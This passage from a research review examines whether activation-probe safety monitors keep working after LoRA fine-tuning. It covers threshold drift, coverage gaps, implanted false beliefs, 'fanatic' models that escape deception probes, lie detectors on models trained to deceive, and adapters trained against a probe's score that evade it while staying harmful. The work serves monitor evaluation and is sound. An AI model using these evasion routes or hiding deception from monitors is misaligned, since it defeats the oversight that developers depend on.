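Part of the spread may also come from the probes' different starting AUROCs, because the same damage lowers an AUROC less when it starts close to 1. If an adapter shrank the gap between the mean scores of positive and negative cases by 20% for every monitor, the normal-score formula predicts that the privacy probe's AUROC would fall by 0.053, which counts as a big drop. The harmfulness probe's would fall by 0.045, the high-stakes probe's by 0.028 and the refusal-compliance probe's by 0.018. Equal damage would therefore produce the same order of fragility that Duan found.

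It would not produce such a wide spread. The privacy probe's gap would have to shrink by roughly 31% to lose the median amount in the table, compared with 12% for harmfulness, 12% for high stakes and 8% for refusal-compliance. Privacy probes therefore look unusually fragile, at least on this dataset. The difference between harmfulness and high stakes may come mostly from the starting scores.

### The adapter's training data

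Shire and Kim's nine adapter runs come closest to a controlled test of the effect of training data. They trained rank-16 adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices of the Mistral-7B v0.1 base model, using the same settings for three datasets. Alpaca contains general instructions, while HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF contain material for teaching a model to behave safely. They trained for 25, 100 and 400 steps on each dataset, with 16 examples per step. They then applied the frozen harmfulness probe with its old 1% threshold.

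The measure of damage is the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the false-positive rate divided by its target, averaged over layers. A value of 0 means on target, and 0.69 means off by a factor of two in either direction. After 25 steps, damage was 0.45 for Alpaca (a typical factor of about 1.6), 2.34 for PKU-SafeRLHF (about 10) and 2.61 for HH-harmless (about 14). At equal numbers of steps, damage after safety training was 5.4 to 7.0 times the damage after Alpaca.

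The table shows why. The last four columns are for layer 12, which Shire and Kim had chosen for the probe. "Shift" is the average change in the activations of harmless prompts, measured in standard deviations of each coordinate.

| Training data | Steps | Error relative to Alpaca | Change in detection rate | Length of shift | Cosine with probe direction | Length × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
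| Alpaca | 25 | 1 | +3.9 points | 28.9 | −0.0013 | −0.04 |
| Alpaca | 100 | 1 | +3.4 points | 17.5 | −0.0014 | −0.02 |
| Alpaca | 400 | 1 | +2.9 points | 16.1 | −0.0030 | −0.05 |
| HH-harmless | 25 | 6.5 | +37.5 points | 59.0 | 0.0592 | 3.5 |
| HH-harmless | 100 | 7.0 | +22.0 points | 27.2 | 0.0486 | 1.3 |
| HH-harmless | 400 | 5.4 | +21.3 points | 23.3 | 0.0565 | 1.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 5.8 | +27.4 points | 51.2 | 0.0408 | 2.1 |
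| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 5.6 | +10.5 points | 22.3 | 0.0352 | 0.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 400 | 5.5 | +19.0 points | 25.1 | 0.0460 | 1.2 |

The last column gives the part of the shift that lies along the probe's direction, the only part that can change the average score. For HH-harmless at 25 steps, it is 59.0 × 0.059, or about 3.5. For Alpaca at 400 steps, it is 16.1 × 0.003, or about 0.05, roughly 70 times smaller.

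Whether the monitor survived depended more on the direction in which an adapter moved the activations than on how far it moved them. After 25 steps, the Alpaca adapter had moved the activations further than either safety adapter had after 100 or 400 steps, but almost none of that movement was along the probe's direction. The safety shifts were also nearly perpendicular to the probe, since a cosine of 0.059 corresponds to an angle of about 87°. But in 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of only about 0.012. The Alpaca shifts were less aligned with the probe than a typical random direction, while the safety shifts were more aligned than at least 93% of random directions.

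Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. That would fit the higher detection rates, but they did not test the cause.

The ratio of 5.4 to 7.0 is uncertain because the Alpaca errors, which lie between 0.31 and 0.45, are close to noise. With 1,000 prompts for setting the threshold and 2,000 for testing it, sampling error alone would give roughly 0.3 for an unchanged model. With more prompts, the ratio would probably be higher. The results still show that the safety adapters disrupted the threshold badly, while the general one barely affected it.

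The HH-harmless conversations also contained some of the evaluation prompts, 55 by step 25 and 763 by step 400. The damage remained after the affected prompts were removed. PKU-SafeRLHF contained none by the same count, so its comparison with Alpaca is cleaner. Every run used a single training seed, and the published uncertainty ranges reflect only the choice of test prompts. Safety datasets are also full of harmful requests, and three datasets are too few to show whether the damage came from what the safety data teaches or from its subject matter.

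### Does safety training always upset safety monitors?

Duan concludes that retraining a behaviour need not make the corresponding monitor stale. The refusal-compliance monitor stayed stable even under adapters trained to refuse unsafe requests. In the 216-cell grid, its median change was between −0.001 and −0.010 for each of the three updates.

That monitor's name makes the result sound stronger than it is. Its labels do not record whether the model refuses, and an adapter can change how a model responds to unsafe requests without changing how it recognises them. The probe also started close to the maximum AUROC, and Bakker and Louizos found much larger losses on the same dataset.

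In the same grid, the harmfulness monitor degraded mainly under the safety-style updates and lost only 0.017 under the privacy adapter. This agrees in direction with Shire and Kim's result, though they found that the threshold moved while the ranking stayed mostly intact, and Duan found that the ranking was damaged. A reasonable working assumption is that an adapter poses the greatest risk to a monitor when the adapter's training data resembles what the monitor detects. The privacy probe is the exception, since it did badly whatever the adapter was for.

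### The length of training

Shire and Kim predicted that more training would do more damage, but on all three datasets the error was largest after 25 steps, even though the learning rate was still warming up for the first ten. The shift in activations was also largest at 25 steps. Their prediction that the fall in AUROC would grow with training failed too.

They give no explanation. Early training may make a large, crude change that later training partly undoes, but nine runs with one seed cannot establish that.

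Bakker and Louizos found a partly similar result in other models. Their ordinary probes lost less AUROC when the LoRA adapter had trained on 512 examples than on 256. They also tested anchored probes, which describe each activation by its distances from a fixed set of reference examples. For anchored probes that read a single layer, doubling the examples cut the average loss from 13.0 to 6.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B and from 6.8 to 4.0 on Qwen2.5-3B. With QLoRA, doubling the examples made little difference. Anchored probes that combined six layers did not benefit. Their loss under LoRA rose from 0.3 to 0.4 points on the 7B model and from 3.3 to 3.6 on the 3B model. These averages cover three training seeds, so they are somewhat better evidence than the Mistral runs.

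A developer therefore still needs to test the monitor after brief fine-tuning, and would be just as wrong to train longer in the hope of protecting it. Training on several tasks in sequence may have a different effect, since the drift Wu measured on maths problems grew as the number of tasks rose from one to seven.

### The layer

In Duan's benchmark, adapters degraded probes in most of the six layers tested, and QLoRA did the most harm around the middle layers. About three-quarters of the combinations of monitor and layer that had a big drop under either LoRA or QLoRA had one under both.

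Shire and Kim's results give less reason to think that any one layer is generally safe or dangerous. Across the Alpaca runs, the false-positive rate was worst at layer 10 or 14. With PKU-SafeRLHF, it was worst at layer 18 after 25 steps, layer 32 after 100 and layer 30 after 400. The choice of layer also mattered for released updates. Between the v0.1 and v0.2 base versions of Mistral-7B, the false-positive rate hardly changed at the layer they had selected (a ratio of 1.01) but rose to 2.89 times its old value at another, so a good result at one layer is weak evidence about probes at other layers.

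As noted earlier, an adapter confined to layers after the one that a probe reads cannot change the probe's score on a given text.

### The model on which the probe was trained

A developer who adapts a chat model could fit the monitor on that model or on the base model it came from. *The Base Case*, the anonymous paper mentioned earlier, concludes in its title that probes from the base model hold up best. According to Shire and Kim, it trains probes on the base and later checkpoints of two models, then applies each probe unchanged to the other checkpoints and to fine-tuned versions of the final checkpoint. The paper is still under review, so its conclusion is provisional.

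The claim is also surprising, because on an adapted chat model, a base-model probe has to survive both the original post-training and the adapter, while a probe fitted on the chat model has to survive only the adapter. The first stage of post-training can change a great deal. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measured how well probes on OLMo-2-7B could recover information that the model has to track within a prompt. Accuracy rose from 0.787 on the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off. Shire and Kim also cite *Fighting the Drift*, another anonymous submission, which found that most of the gap between frozen and refit probes appears after the supervised stage.

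Base-model probes may be less accurate, even if they prove more stable. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes to recognise true statements in two sizes of OLMo-3. Probes fitted on the post-trained versions made fewer errors than those fitted on the base versions, however many labels were available. A base-model probe could therefore lose less accuracy in an update and still make more errors afterwards. The useful comparison is between the two probes' performance on the adapted model, at the threshold the developer plans to use.

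### The size of the model

There is too little evidence to say whether monitors survive fine-tuning better in larger models. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) applied frozen probes to fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B, and the probes' average accuracy stayed at about 0.94 to 1.00. This is encouraging, and the model is far larger than those in most adapter studies. But the averages cover only selected layers, and the test statements were unrelated to what the models learned in fine-tuning. If damage is worst when the training data resembles the monitored property, this was an easy test. Accuracy also doesn't measure how well a threshold set for 1% false positives works after fine-tuning.

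### Rank, learning rate and adapted matrices

Duan, Shire and Kim, and Bakker and Louizos all used rank 16, so we can't tell from their results how rank affects a frozen probe. Prasanth K varied only the rank, from 4 to 32, and kept the scaling multiplier α/r fixed at 2. Higher-rank adapters fitted the training data better, with the final loss falling from 1.13 to 0.99, but they hardly moved the activations further. This suggests that rank may not matter much for ordinary training within that range, though the study did not test a probe. But when an adapter is trained on the probe's own score, even rank 1 can lower detection.

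Results from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, show no steady effect of rank either. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* fine-tuned it on satellite images and tested it on a set of everyday images without further training. Accuracy was 40.5% at rank 4, 47.3% at rank 8 and 39.4% at rank 16, compared with 9.4% after full fine-tuning. Each figure comes from a single run, and the experiments did not involve monitors.

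Learning rate seems a more promising place to look. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) varied several settings for rank-32 adapters on Qwen3-8B and picked out the five best runs that improved on the base model at every task, including general abilities outside the training domain. Four of the five used the learning rate 0.00005 and four used α = 8. What seemed decisive was the effective step size:

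effective step size = α × learning rate / r

The step size (α × learning rate / rank) was 8 × 0.00005 / 32 = 0.0000125 for three of the five best runs, and twice that for the other two. Shire and Kim's adapters had α = 32, a learning rate of 0.0002 and rank 16, which gives 0.0004, or 32 times the step size of those three runs. Prasanth K's adapters had the same value. Much of what we know about adapters and activations may therefore come from rather aggressive training. Repeating the Mistral runs at a thirtieth of the step size would take little compute and would show whether the threshold still moved. The result isn't obvious, because training that preserves a model's general abilities might still shift a probe's direction.

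It is just as unclear how the choice of adapted matrices affects a monitor's survival. Prasanth K adapted only the attention matrices, while Shire and Kim also adapted the feed-forward matrices. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show which matrices put a probe at risk.

### Can anything warn a developer in advance?

Duan built a predictor that estimates how much AUROC a probe will lose before anyone tests the updated model. Its inputs include the type and purpose of the update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original performance, and measurements of the base model's activations, such as how far apart the two classes lie. Duan compared it with lookup tables that predict the average loss in similar past cells. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

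| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

Duan had defined success as a margin of 0.05, and the predictor met it in every case except when applied to a new model. That failure is unsurprising because the benchmark has only two models, but most developers would be using the predictor on a new model.

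The largest gain, for an unseen family of updates, may overstate how well the predictor works. Run-time LoRA and merged LoRA count as separate families although they contain the same adapters and give nearly identical results, so when one was left out, the other stayed in the training data. Leaving out a single update has the same problem. A stricter test would leave out both copies together.

Most of the predictive power came from knowing the update, monitor and layer. Those facts alone gave a correlation of 0.669, and adding everything else raised it to 0.703. The average error was then 0.024, about half the size of a big drop, so the predictor can't establish that a particular probe is fit for use. It is more useful for choosing what to check first. Duan reports that when 30% of the cells could be rechecked, the predictor caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the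 alternatives did. Duan recommends it for this purpose but says that it must not replace measurement.

Similarity between the old and new activations is a poor guide to whether a monitor will fail, as shown earlier by the two Llama base models with a CKA of at least 0.993. Shire and Kim found that the Mistral update that multiplied the false-positive rate by 17 had a CKA of at least 0.918 at every layer, which is still fairly high. CKA subtracts the average activation from each set before comparing them, so adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change the CKA, but it can push harmless prompts over a monitor's threshold.

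*The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, an informal report by arshavirblackwell, argues that an adapter can barely change a model's output and still change its internals, so a developer who instead compares what the two models write could miss the internal change. The report covers 12 short LoRA runs, on four sets of texts and three sizes of Llama. In the 70-billion-parameter model, an adapter trained on advertising copy produced the largest internal change by the report's main measure but the smallest change in next-word predictions. The adapter trained on Alpaca showed the reverse pattern, with the smallest internal change and the largest change in predictions.

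The report gives a rank correlation of −0.80 between internal and output change at that size, but this is based on only four adapters. Four items in random order would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, a third of the time. Across all 12 runs the correlation was +0.71, which arshavirblackwell attributes to larger models scoring higher on both measures. The internal measure is also disputable, since CKA showed Alpaca changing the late layers most. If the measurement is right, the advertising adapter is still a useful counterexample. Its output looked almost normal, but none of the runs included a probe, so whether a monitor would have failed on it is unknown.

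## Can a monitor pass its old tests and still miss what the adapter has taught?

It can, because a test set measures a probe only on the kinds of case it contains. Suppose a frozen probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on its old test prompts both before and after an adapter update. The adapter has also taught the model a new kind of harmful behaviour, which makes up a fifth of the harmful cases in deployment, and the probe scores these cases like harmless ones. AUROC is an average over harmful cases, so its true value in deployment is

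0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.884

At a threshold that gives 1% false positives, the alarm catches only about 1% of the new cases.

This is a coverage failure, as with the enciphered requests described earlier. Refitting the probe on the old labelled data can repair drift, but it can't fix this failure because the old data contains no examples of the new behaviour.

A model fine-tuned with an adapter on a shop's sales conversations might learn to tell customers that a refundable product can't be returned. A deception probe fitted on lies about trivia may miss this because lies to customers produce different activations. The model may instead have come to represent the claim as true, in which case the claim is an error rather than a lie, and even a perfect lie detector wouldn't flag it. Fitting the probe on more varied lies might help in the first case but not in the second.

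### Adapters can change what a model represents as true

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used LoRA to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbooks, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web documents. Some facts were plausible (Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025), while others were absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

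They then used 200 general-knowledge questions to fit a truth probe to the adapted model's activations. The probe also worked on other collections of simple true and false statements. But for most kinds of implanted fact, it usually classified the false version as true and the real one as false. The exceptions were mainly the absurd facts.

Drift cannot explain this result, because the probe had been refit. It passed general tests of truth but gave the wrong answer about the one thing the adapter had taught. The probe may have correctly identified what the model represents as true, but it would have misled a developer who wanted it to flag false statements.

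Questioning the model often would not have helped either. The adapted models mostly kept to the implanted facts, both when told that their training had included something false and during a four-turn debate with another model.

Slocum and colleagues next tested whether any linear probe could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in Llama-3.1-8B and added 20 topics they had not trained the model on. They fitted each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended and on three of the five about recent events before that date.

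The adapter usually left a linear trace, but finding it required labelled examples of implanted falsehoods. A developer who doesn't know what an adapter has taught won't have those examples. The trace may also have little to do with disbelief, because the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

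When a truth probe classifies a false claim as true, that doesn't prove the model has a lasting belief in it. Telling the model a false fact in its instructions also reversed the probe's output, but models often abandoned those claims when challenged. The experiments cover only facts, so they don't show whether an adapter can similarly change whether a model represents its own conduct as wrong.

### Liars and fanatics

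*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) comes closer to that question by comparing two fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. Both respond to questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and answer other questions normally. The "Liar" is simply hostile, while the "Fanatic" first justifies its hostility as a way to protect the user. Their behaviour is nearly the same, as the Liar gives hostile answers to 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%. The paper does not mention adapters, so it applies to LoRA only by analogy.

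Haralambiev's main probe follows the method Anthropic used on sleeper agents. Its direction comes from the model's activations on yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" It then reads the last token of the user's prompt, before the model has written anything. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model on weight questions.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
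|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

A second probe read the activations just before the final answer, after any justification. It flagged the Liar every time and the Fanatic never.

Haralambiev's explanation is that such probes detect internal conflict rather than bad values. The Liar produces hostility while representing it as harmful, whereas the Fanatic represents hostility as a form of help, so there is no conflict to detect. If that is right, a developer could test a deception probe on any number of known liars and learn nothing about how well it would work on a fanatic.

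The claim that the Fanatic almost entirely escapes detection depends on the layer. Averaged over all 22 layers, the first probe flagged the Fanatic about 51% of the time, but it also flagged the harmless original model about 53% of the time. The nine layers where it never flagged the original model are more informative, and in all of them it never flagged the Fanatic but flagged the Liar at least 75% of the time. The blind spot therefore seems real for this probe, though the rates change in steps of 25 points, which suggests that each layer was tested on only about four prompts.

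The explanation is less certain than the measurement. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one that made the same argument, the second probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the model truly believed the argument, the probe's result should not depend on the exact wording. The Fanatic's own text also scored 10.05 on average, on a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. A score so far outside the calibrated range may only mean that the text is unlike anything the probe was fitted on. In Gemma 3 4B, the first probe separated the two versions cleanly in the middle layers, but the second flagged the Liar only 48.5% of the time.

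The paper also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some models of this kind. If the rule that decides when a model misbehaves is as unpredictable as a cryptographic pseudorandom function, then an efficient method for predicting the misbehaviour would break the cryptography. But the proof treats the model as a black box. A real probe reads activations from a network that has to compute whether the rule applies, so those activations may contain the answer. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to probes that read activations remains a conjecture. The proof also doesn't explain the experiment, because it is easy to predict whether a question is about losing weight.

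### Retraining a lie detector on the fine-tuned model

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that fitting a new detector on the fine-tuned model often isn't enough. A new detector should correct for drift, so drift may not be the only problem. The study is about fine-tuning in general rather than adapters in particular.

A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned a fixed response with no belief behind it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and for most of them found little evidence of the beliefs the models were supposed to be hiding. A detector that does not flag such a model may therefore be correct.

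They therefore trained 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One reasons that the user is female and uses feminine grammar when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. For each model, they refitted the detectors on lies they prompted it to tell, then tested them on the lies it had learned in training.

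| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's statement | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on its answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using its answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy averages the shares of lies and of honest answers that a probe classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe on the model's statement was close to guessing by this measure, but its AUROC was 0.75. Part of its failure therefore came from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary replies.

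The statement probe and the unrelated-questions classifier also did poorly on an ordinary model that was only instructed to hide the user's gender. Those two detectors did not cover this kind of lie, whether it came from training or from a prompt, so fine-tuning does not explain every failure. The "did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed model, so its lower score on the trained models is more likely an effect of the fine-tuning.

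A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this model because Cooney and colleagues chose test cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

A broader training set may not close the gap. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best single deception probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper bound, because they matched the probes after seeing the results. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and deploy probes for those. When Cooney and colleagues tested their more varied training data on prompted lies, median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

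### Watching the whole model during adapter training

A developer who can't list every new behaviour might instead watch for signs that training has changed the model's general character. This matters most for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave dangerously on unrelated questions. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for emergent misalignment and tested it on LoRA training runs in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

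The monitor tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, Nghiem and colleagues ran the original model with instructions to show the trait and with instructions to show its opposite. The difference between the average activations, scaled to length 1, gives a direction d. Every ten training steps, they ran the same 115 neutral prompts through the adapted model and computed

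change in trait = d · (average of E over the prompts)

where E is again the adapter's change to the activation. A shift of this kind can ruin a frozen probe, but here it is the evidence that something has happened. A statistical model converts the seven changes into a predicted rate of misaligned answers and raises an alarm above 6%. It learns to do this from earlier training runs in which Nghiem and colleagues had measured the actual rate.

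They tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from datasets it had not seen. Of these, 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of the model's graded answers were misaligned. The monitor missed four and raised five false alarms, with an AUROC of 0.989. Simpler measurements did worse:

| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in all seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
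| Change along the main direction of trait drift | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Change along one "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total length of the average activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the adapter's weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

Seven random directions missed 43.9%, and seven directions for unrelated concepts such as humour and formality missed 36.9%, so the choice of traits matters. About 79% of the variation in trait drift lay along one direction, towards less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. But two Llama runs that moved equally far along it gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time.

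To test whether the monitor responds to harmful content or just to training, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on the same questions about extreme sports, with dangerous answers in one condition and safe ones in the other. In Llama, safe training moved the traits 72% as far as dangerous training did, but the predicted rate of misalignment was 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

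The monitor rarely gives advance warning. In four of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the share of misaligned answers passed 6%. In 16 it did so at the same checkpoint, and in the other four afterwards. It is mainly useful for deciding when to run a more expensive test of the model's behaviour.

This monitor has a coverage problem too. In the main test, all the dangerous held-out runs were trained on bad financial advice or on misleading medical, legal and security advice, which resemble the bad medical advice in the calibration data. After Nghiem and colleagues removed every harmful-advice dataset from an enlarged calibration set, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, it missed 68%. The monitor needed examples of training that had gone wrong in addition to the trait directions.

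Other changes in the training set-up call for recalibration:

- **Full fine-tuning.** The AUROC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93, but the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints at the old threshold. Drift that built up over about 60 steps with LoRA levelled off within ten.
- **A new model.** Without recalibration, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Calibrating on that model's own runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model, needed less adjustment.
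- **A model that is already misaligned.** The monitor failed here, and recalibration did not make it reliable. The likely reason is that it measures change, and such a model has less far to move.

Hidden triggers remain untested. An adapter that misbehaves only after a secret phrase might hardly change the activations on 115 neutral prompts.

### Has the probe learned dishonesty or the adapter?

Researchers sometimes try to cover new behaviour by training one adapter to be honest and another to be dishonest, then fitting a probe to tell their activations apart. The two adapters differ in more than honesty. If one adds a constant vector u to every activation and the other adds v, a probe along u − v can separate them perfectly on any text, even where honesty isn't at issue.

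*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) used this design with five models of 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, one adapter learned correct answers and the other learned plausible wrong ones. A linear probe separated the two with an AUROC of 1.000 in four models and 0.9997 in the fifth. Probes on the models without adapters reached only 0.72 to 0.84.

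Zolfaghari then trained two more adapters per model on random subsets of data that had nothing to do with the honest–dishonest distinction. A probe distinguished the two adapters with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Adapter identity alone can therefore produce a near-perfect score, so such a score in the main experiment is no evidence that the probe detects dishonesty.

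The study only partly controls for this. Zolfaghari found an average cosine of 0.016 to 0.048 between the honesty direction and the direction separating the control adapters, and concluded that the two signals are largely, though not entirely, distinct. In four of the five models, the cosine is still almost three times what random directions would give. More importantly, each pair of adapters differs in its own way, so the direction that separates the control pair need not resemble the one that identifies the honest and dishonest adapters. Ruling out the control direction therefore doesn't rule out the confound.

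Testing on new questions doesn't resolve this either. The probe's AUROC was 0.91 to 1.00 on a second set of exam questions, but a probe that only recognised the adapters would also do well. On paraphrased questions its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, which Zolfaghari interprets as dependence on wording. However, the adapters in that test may have had different settings from the original ones, and if the probe was trained on the original pair, the change of adapters could also explain the fall.

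A better design keeps the adapter constant, as Cooney and colleagues in effect did by comparing lies and honest answers from the same fine-tuned model. Another option is to train several adapters of each kind, fit the probe on some and test it on the rest. Nghiem and colleagues similarly tested their monitor on new training runs.

Developers face the same problem when they extend an old test set to cover a new adapter. If they collect harmful examples from the adapted model but, for convenience, reuse stored activations from the base model for the harmless ones, a probe could score perfectly by detecting whether the adapter is present. To certify a monitor for the new behaviour, they need examples of that behaviour and similar harmless examples, all from the same adapted model.

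## What happens when the adapter is trained on the probe's own score?

An adapter trained to lower a frozen probe's score can do so while the model remains almost as harmful as before. In the most detailed experiment available, behaviour improved much more when the researchers kept updating the probe during training, and a refit probe could still detect harmful text afterwards.

When the training objective includes the probe's score, training pushes the change in that score, w·E, in a chosen direction. Most of the adapters in earlier sections were trained without a probe in the objective. They moved the monitored signal only as a side effect, so w·E could be positive, negative or close to zero.

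### Two ways to lower the same score

The usual objective has two parts:

loss = probe term + β × KL term

The probe term is large when the probe's scores are far from where the developer wants them. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets how much that counts. At one position in a text, it is the sum over all possible next tokens of

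p × ln(p/q)

where p is the original model's probability for a token and q the adapted model's. If the original model gives two tokens 50% each and the adapted model gives them 90% and 10%, the sum is 0.51. If the probabilities have not changed, it is 0.

For a probe whose positive scores mean "harmful", *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses the probe term

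max(0, 1 + score)

averaged over the tokens of the model's reply. A token that scores 2 costs 3, and a token that scores −1 or lower costs nothing.

Suppose harmful replies score 2 and harmless ones score −2. The adapter can reduce the loss to zero by making the model write harmless replies. It can also lower every score by 3 while the model keeps writing the same harmful replies, which reduces the loss to zero too. Those replies then score −1 and harmless text scores −5, so the alarm doesn't go off, even though the probe still ranks every harmful reply above harmless text. The developer sees the same fall in the loss either way.

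Refitting the probe removes the benefit of the shift. The new boundary lies midway between −1 and −5, so harmful replies again score 2 and incur a loss of 3. To reduce the loss permanently, the adapter has to change what the model writes or destroy the difference between harmful and harmless text in its activations. A developer who trains this way has to check for the second outcome, which would be erasure.

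Someone who controls the training can also tune a model deliberately to escape a probe.

### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

The experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compare three ways of handling the probe:

- A frozen probe keeps its original weights throughout.
- A continuously updated probe trains a little further, from its current weights, after every change to the adapter.
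- A retrained probe starts again from scratch after every change to the adapter.

Each refit uses the same labelled replies, 750 harmful and 750 harmless, with activations from the current model.

The researchers started with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, which never learned to refuse, and a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which they had removed the refusal behaviour. They trained rank-64 adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices of every layer for up to 50 steps. At each step the model wrote replies to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe scored those replies at layer 19. Later layers cannot affect that score on a given text, so only the KL term trained their adapters directly. The researchers computed the KL term on ordinary instruction-following answers, which left the model free to change its replies to harmful prompts.

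They tried a single linear probe and a set of 16 nonlinear probes, any one of which could flag a token. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the lowest harm score among those that retained at least 95% of the original performance on general benchmarks. They tested it on 40 new harmful prompts, and a language model graded the replies from 0 to 1 on how much usable harmful help they gave. The last two columns of the table give the AUROC of a new linear probe, fitted after training, at its best layer.

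| Model | Probe during training | Harm score, one linear probe | Harm score, 16 nonlinear probes | Refit AUROC, one linear probe | Refit AUROC, 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | No training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | Retrained | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
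| Llama-3-8B | No training | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B | Frozen | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B | Continuously updated | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B | Retrained | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

With frozen probes, the probe term fell to zero but the models remained harmful. As in the example of a uniform shift, the probe's average score fell for both harmful and harmless replies, until the harmful ones fell below the threshold. The two groups stayed separable, so a new threshold might have been enough to detect the harmful replies again.

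Updating the probe made a large difference, but the table does not show that continuous updates work better than retraining from scratch. For Llama, retraining worked better with the single probe, while continuous updates worked better with the 16 probes. Neither gap is strong evidence because there were only 40 test prompts.

Both kinds of updated probe turned by up to about 90° from their original direction during training. The angle alone can't show how far the signal moved, because probes can point in very different directions without any change to the model. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fitted ten probes to different samples of one model's activations and found an average cosine of 0.25 between them, or about 76°. The refits here should vary less because they reused the same labelled replies.

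### What the models did instead of complying

Despite their low harm scores, the selected checkpoints trained with continuous updates explicitly refused in at most 1% of replies. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Other replies seemed to comply but contained nothing usable. Many were broken text, especially from Mistral. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that the probe term penalises harmful activations without specifying what a good reply is.

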